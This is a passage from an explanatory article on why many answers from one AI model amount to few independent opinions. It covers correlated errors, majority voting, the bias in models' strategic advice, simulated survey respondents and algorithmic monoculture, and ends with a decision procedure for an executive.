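
The difference depends on how strongly the advisers' errors are correlated. If every pair of answers has the same correlation, ρ, *n* answers are worth

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. The formula comes from the variance of an average. For *n* independent estimates, each with variance σ², the average has a variance of σ²/*n*. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, because each estimate shares some of its error with the other *n* − 1. The effective number is the number of independent estimates whose average would have the same variance.

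| Answers | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred answers are worth about as much as two independent ones, and the first ten provide most of that. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which applies the formula to panels of AI judges, points out that the effective number of independent answers can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

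Correlations near 0.5 occur in practice. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software had a correlation of about 0.52, making them equivalent to 1.6 independent evaluations. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, making the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Both panels combined different models, and repeated answers from a single model are probably more correlated.

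The executive can't work out ρ from her ten answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that some questions are harder for the model than others, and that all its samples for a question share that difficulty. The resulting correlation appears only across many questions, so to estimate ρ she would need the model's answers to a set of past decisions with known results.

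### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Each answer's error has a random part, which differs between samples, and a part that all the samples share. Suppose a model's forecasts of first-year sales are 20% too high on average, and individual forecasts vary around that average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Averaging a hundred forecasts cuts the standard deviation to one percentage point, but the result is still about 20% too high. The average may do more harm than a single forecast because it looks more precise.

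*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the equivalent result for votes. If each vote has probability *p* of being right and any two votes have correlation ρ, the variance of the share of correct votes falls toward *p*(1 − *p*)ρ rather than zero as the number of votes grows.

Even the effective number can be too high. It accounts for shared errors that change from one question to the next, such as too much optimism about one market and too little about another, but not for a constant bias. If a model overestimates every market by 20%, the correlation is unaffected.

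### When a majority vote helps

Someone looking for the best idea can discard the weak ones, but a vote counts every answer. Voting works best when a question has one correct answer and many wrong ones. Suppose a model solves a sum correctly in 30% of samples and gives each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. A single sample is usually wrong, but a vote over many samples will almost always pick the right answer.

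Computer scientists call this method self-consistency. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), choosing the most common of 40 answers raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an early Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school math problems.

Voting helps strong models less, because their remaining errors are more consistent. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results from voting over five samples on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Small models gained 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points, though for one of them voting corrected 98 answers and made 58 correct answers wrong. Leading models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions, and they were usually just as consistent on the questions they got wrong. For GPT-5, voting corrected 18 answers and made none wrong.

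*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that models trained to reason are wrong less often but tend to repeat the same wrong answer, which makes voting among repeated answers less effective. It also tested seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, on eight models and five sets of questions. None of the 280 combinations was reliably better than a plain majority vote.

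Taking a vote over more samples can lower accuracy. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, so the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which that answer is correct. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 40% of samples, the majority of 11 samples is correct only about 25% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems it tested. Agreement among the samples didn't indicate which problems voting would hurt.

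Disagreement can still be a useful warning. *BARS* (2026) describes a rule that declines to answer when the leading answers are nearly tied. On one set of mathematics problems, it declined half the questions, and accuracy on the rest was 82.5%, up from 70.0%. But no rule of this kind can detect a model that is consistently wrong. If the executive's ten answers had split five to five, she would have known not to rely on them, but getting yes nine times doesn't assure her that yes is right.

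Her question also lacks the features that make voting work. She can't check the answer before committing money, and a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all the errors are votes for that same answer.

### Asking a second model

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of that agreement would occur by chance because such questions have few options. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

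The researchers blame correlated errors for the vote's poor result, but the weaker models' votes must also have contributed. A company also doesn't always know in advance which model is best. Still, *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports a compatible finding on competition mathematics, where reasoning from a second model could improve a weaker model's results but showed no advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

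Business decisions often can't be checked against a known correct answer, but researchers can test whether two models agree more than two people would. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) did this in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, using 2,523 sets of highlights that people had made for their own reasons while reading 120 web documents. Eighteen models ranked the sentences in each document by importance, and the researchers kept each model's top fifth.

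In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader or model chose 14. Two readers had about 4.1 of these in common, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7. Much of this overlap arises because readers and models both favour sentences in certain positions and of certain lengths. After the researchers subtracted the overlap that position and length would produce, 0.6 shared sentences remained for the readers and 2.8 for the models. The table gives the same measure as a proportion of the sentences each reader or model chose.

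| | Agreement with itself | Agreement with another |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 0.239 | 0.040 |
| GPT-5.4 (the other model is Claude Opus 5) | 0.272 | 0.203 |

It would be a mistake to compare the model's 0.272 with the readers' 0.040 and conclude that models are seven times as alike as people. The first figure describes one model answering twice, and the second describes two different people. Nakayashiki and Watanabe point out this mismatch in an earlier study of text labelling. Compared like with like, a reader is nearly as consistent as the model, and the large difference is between 0.203 and 0.040. (The reader's 0.239 is probably too high, because it comes from two random selections of the same highlights and not from a second reading.)

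GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 are also unusually alike. The median agreement across all 153 pairs of models was 0.093, a little over twice the figure for readers, and the smallest models agreed with one another no more than readers did. The size of the gap between models and readers also depends on how the sentences were selected. The researchers used each model's highest-ranked sentences but a random selection of each reader's highlights. When they selected the models' sentences the same way as the readers' highlights, the leading pair's agreement fell from 0.203 to 0.122.

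The models had instructions and the readers didn't, which may explain more of the gap. One of the researchers also runs the highlighting platform. But no model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader did, so two models can agree closely without reflecting what people think is important. For the executive, a second leading model's yes will probably add less than a second person's opinion.

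### Repeated advice on strategy

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, tested questions much like the executive's. They gave seven leading models seven choices between two strategies, such as offering a distinctive product or competing on low cost, and repeated each choice 50 times per model. On most of the choices, nearly all the models leaned the same way, favouring distinctive products over low cost, using AI to help workers over replacing them, and long-term over short-term results.

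The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials with different prompts on GPT-5. Where the model usually chose distinctive products or helping workers, no change of prompt reduced the share of that answer by as much as 2%. On the other five choices, the prompts moved the answers by about 22%, sometimes toward the usual answer and sometimes away. Most of this effect came from the order of the options, and reversing the order made the usual answer 19% less likely. Describing the company, for example as a technology startup or a traditional construction firm, moved the answers by only 11% on average.

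This is strong evidence that the advice leans one way, but it doesn't show that the advice is wrong, because nobody followed it to see what happened. Many companies might do well with a distinctive product. But if the advice is nearly the same for a startup and a builder, it probably depends little on the facts of either business.

A simulation can provide the missing results. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 models run a fictional battery company for up to eight years, dividing its research budget between an established technology and an emerging one. The score combined profit, revenue and final sales of the new technology. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the average of 249 MBA students, but later ones, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below it. The later models earned good profits but invested too little in the new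 technology.

The comparison with students is imperfect because their course covered this kind of problem. A company that cared only about profit would also rank the models differently. The result seems to conflict with the advice that Romasanta and colleagues collected, in which ChatGPT favoured exploring new opportunities over exploiting the existing business. The tasks were different, but a model's answer to a general question about strategy may not reliably predict the decisions it would make with a budget.

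Combining varied answers can help with decisions. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) had several models compare business plans, using different assigned roles and prompts. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined rankings tended to resemble those of human experts. Varying the models and prompts may have cancelled some errors that repeating one prompt would have kept. The experts could also be wrong, so rankings that resemble theirs may not predict which businesses succeed.

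### Simulated customers

The executive could also have a model answer a survey as a thousand different customers instead of asking it for advice. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) tested this on 14,000 people from 28 countries who had taken the European Social Survey. The study gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini a prompt with 31 facts about each person, including age, income and personal values, and had them answer 15 attitude questions as that person. It then compared the models' answers with the person's own.

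| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of answers, relative to people's | 1 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Average share of the most common answer | 30% | 47% | 46% |
| Variance that the 31 facts don't explain | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

Asked about their interest in politics, 33% of people chose "quite interested", compared with 80% of Gemini's simulated respondents and 89% of GPT-5-mini's. One in five people said they were not at all interested, compared with about one in a thousand simulated respondents.

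Real people with the same profile differ for reasons that the profile leaves out, and these differences are most of what the models missed. Repeating the prompts didn't make up for them. When the researchers ran 1,000 of the GPT-5-mini prompts three times each, the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among people that the profile didn't explain.

Gemini's simulated answers varied more than people's on six of the 15 questions, including trust in others, because it exaggerated the differences between profiles. Personas can therefore increase the spread of answers, as they did for product ideas, without reproducing the spread among real people.

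*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) also reports that earlier research consistently found too little variance. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) compared whole sets of answers and found that six models produced no close match for some kinds of real respondent. In their main tests, the models did worse than a simple program that drew each answer separately from the human totals.

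Simulated customers' answers vary less than real customers' answers, which matters when a product depends on a minority of buyers. If 15% of real customers would love the product and the rest wouldn't buy it, nearly all the simulated customers could express mild interest. Suchecki and Florès consider simulated respondents suitable for testing a questionnaire or comparing broad groups, but not for studying differences within a group.

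### When competitors use the same accurate model

A model can improve each company's decisions and still make the companies worse off as a group. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can happen when two companies hire from the same candidates. In their setup, the companies choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A company can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both companies the same ranking.

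In an invented example, three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to any firm. A firm's own ranking is correct 80% of the time, the algorithm's is correct 88% of the time, and an incorrect ranking is exactly backwards.

- If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the candidates worth 10 and 2 when it is correct. When it is wrong, they hire those worth 0 and 2, and both miss the best person. The average total is 0.88 × 12 + 0.12 × 2 = 10.80.
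- If each firm makes its own ranking, both are correct 64% of the time and hire the candidates worth 10 and 2. In 32% of cases only one is correct, and they hire those worth 10 and 0. Both are wrong only 4% of the time. The average total is 0.64 × 12 + 0.32 × 10 + 0.04 × 2 = 10.96.

The algorithm is better than either firm's own ranking, but the two firms miss the best candidate a third as often when they use separate rankings as when they both use the algorithm. Each firm still has a reason to use the algorithm, because it raises the average value of that firm's own hire.

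| | Competitor ranks candidates itself | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks candidates itself | 5.48 | 5.21 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.01 | 5.40 |

Whatever the competitor does, the firm does better with the algorithm. Both therefore adopt it and end up with 5.40 instead of 5.48.

The loss is small, and it disappears if the algorithm is correct more than about 90% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found small losses in their examples, about 4% in one and less than 1% in another. Some ways of modelling errors produced no loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that the risk to overall welfare doesn't seem grave in the markets it models.

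Raghavan has since argued that shared algorithms are less harmful than critics suppose. In simulations in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), firms made the best hires when they all used the average of many independent estimates. They did slightly worse when each used its own estimate, and worst when they all shared a single estimate. A shared tool can therefore work well if it combines independent information, which repeated samples from one model don't provide. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that collecting such information would always be practical.

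The shared error could be more expensive when companies are deciding whether to enter a market than when they are hiring. Two firms can't hire the same person, but ten companies that all get the answer "yes" can enter the same market and divide its customers.

### A procedure for the executive

The model can still help the executive if she uses it to test the plan and looks elsewhere for independent opinions.

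1. **Record people's views first.** Before anyone sees the model's answers, each person writes down a recommendation, a probability of success and the main reason. They shouldn't see one another's answers yet either.
2. **Choose people who know different things.** A salesperson in the new market, someone from finance and a former competitor are likely to make different mistakes. If five people's errors correlate at 0.2, they are worth about 2.8 independent opinions, more than any number of samples with a correlation of 0.5.
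3. **Reverse the order of the options.** Run the question in several fresh sessions with "enter" first and in as many with "stay out" first. If the recommendation changes with the order, disregard it.
4. **Reword the question.** Ask whether the company should stay out, or how it should spend the same money among several projects. A plan that wins only when it is the sole proposal hasn't beaten anything.
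5. **Ask for the case against.** In a separate session, ask for the strongest argument for staying out, with examples of companies that failed in similar markets, and check that the examples are real. Romasanta and colleagues recommend making the model argue for the option it tends to neglect.
6. **Count all the model's answers as one opinion.** The arguments may deserve attention, but the number of sessions that produced them doesn't.

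Steps 3 and 4 can expose an answer that depends on wording, but not a bias that appears under every wording, as the preference for distinctive products did, so the procedure also needs people. In the study of highlights, one reader's agreement with the consensus of others rose from 0.031 when two readers formed the consensus to about 0.056 when six did, though only 15 documents had enough readers for this test.

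The order of the steps matters because someone who has read a fluent recommendation may repeat it, and then their agreement adds little. The evidence for this comes mainly from creative work, where people who wrote their own ideas before using AI kept most of the variety in their ideas. None of these studies tested whether the full procedure leads to better decisions. A company that keeps the written forecasts can compare them with outcomes. After a few dozen decisions, it can estimate how often the model and each adviser are right, and how often they are wrong on the same decision.
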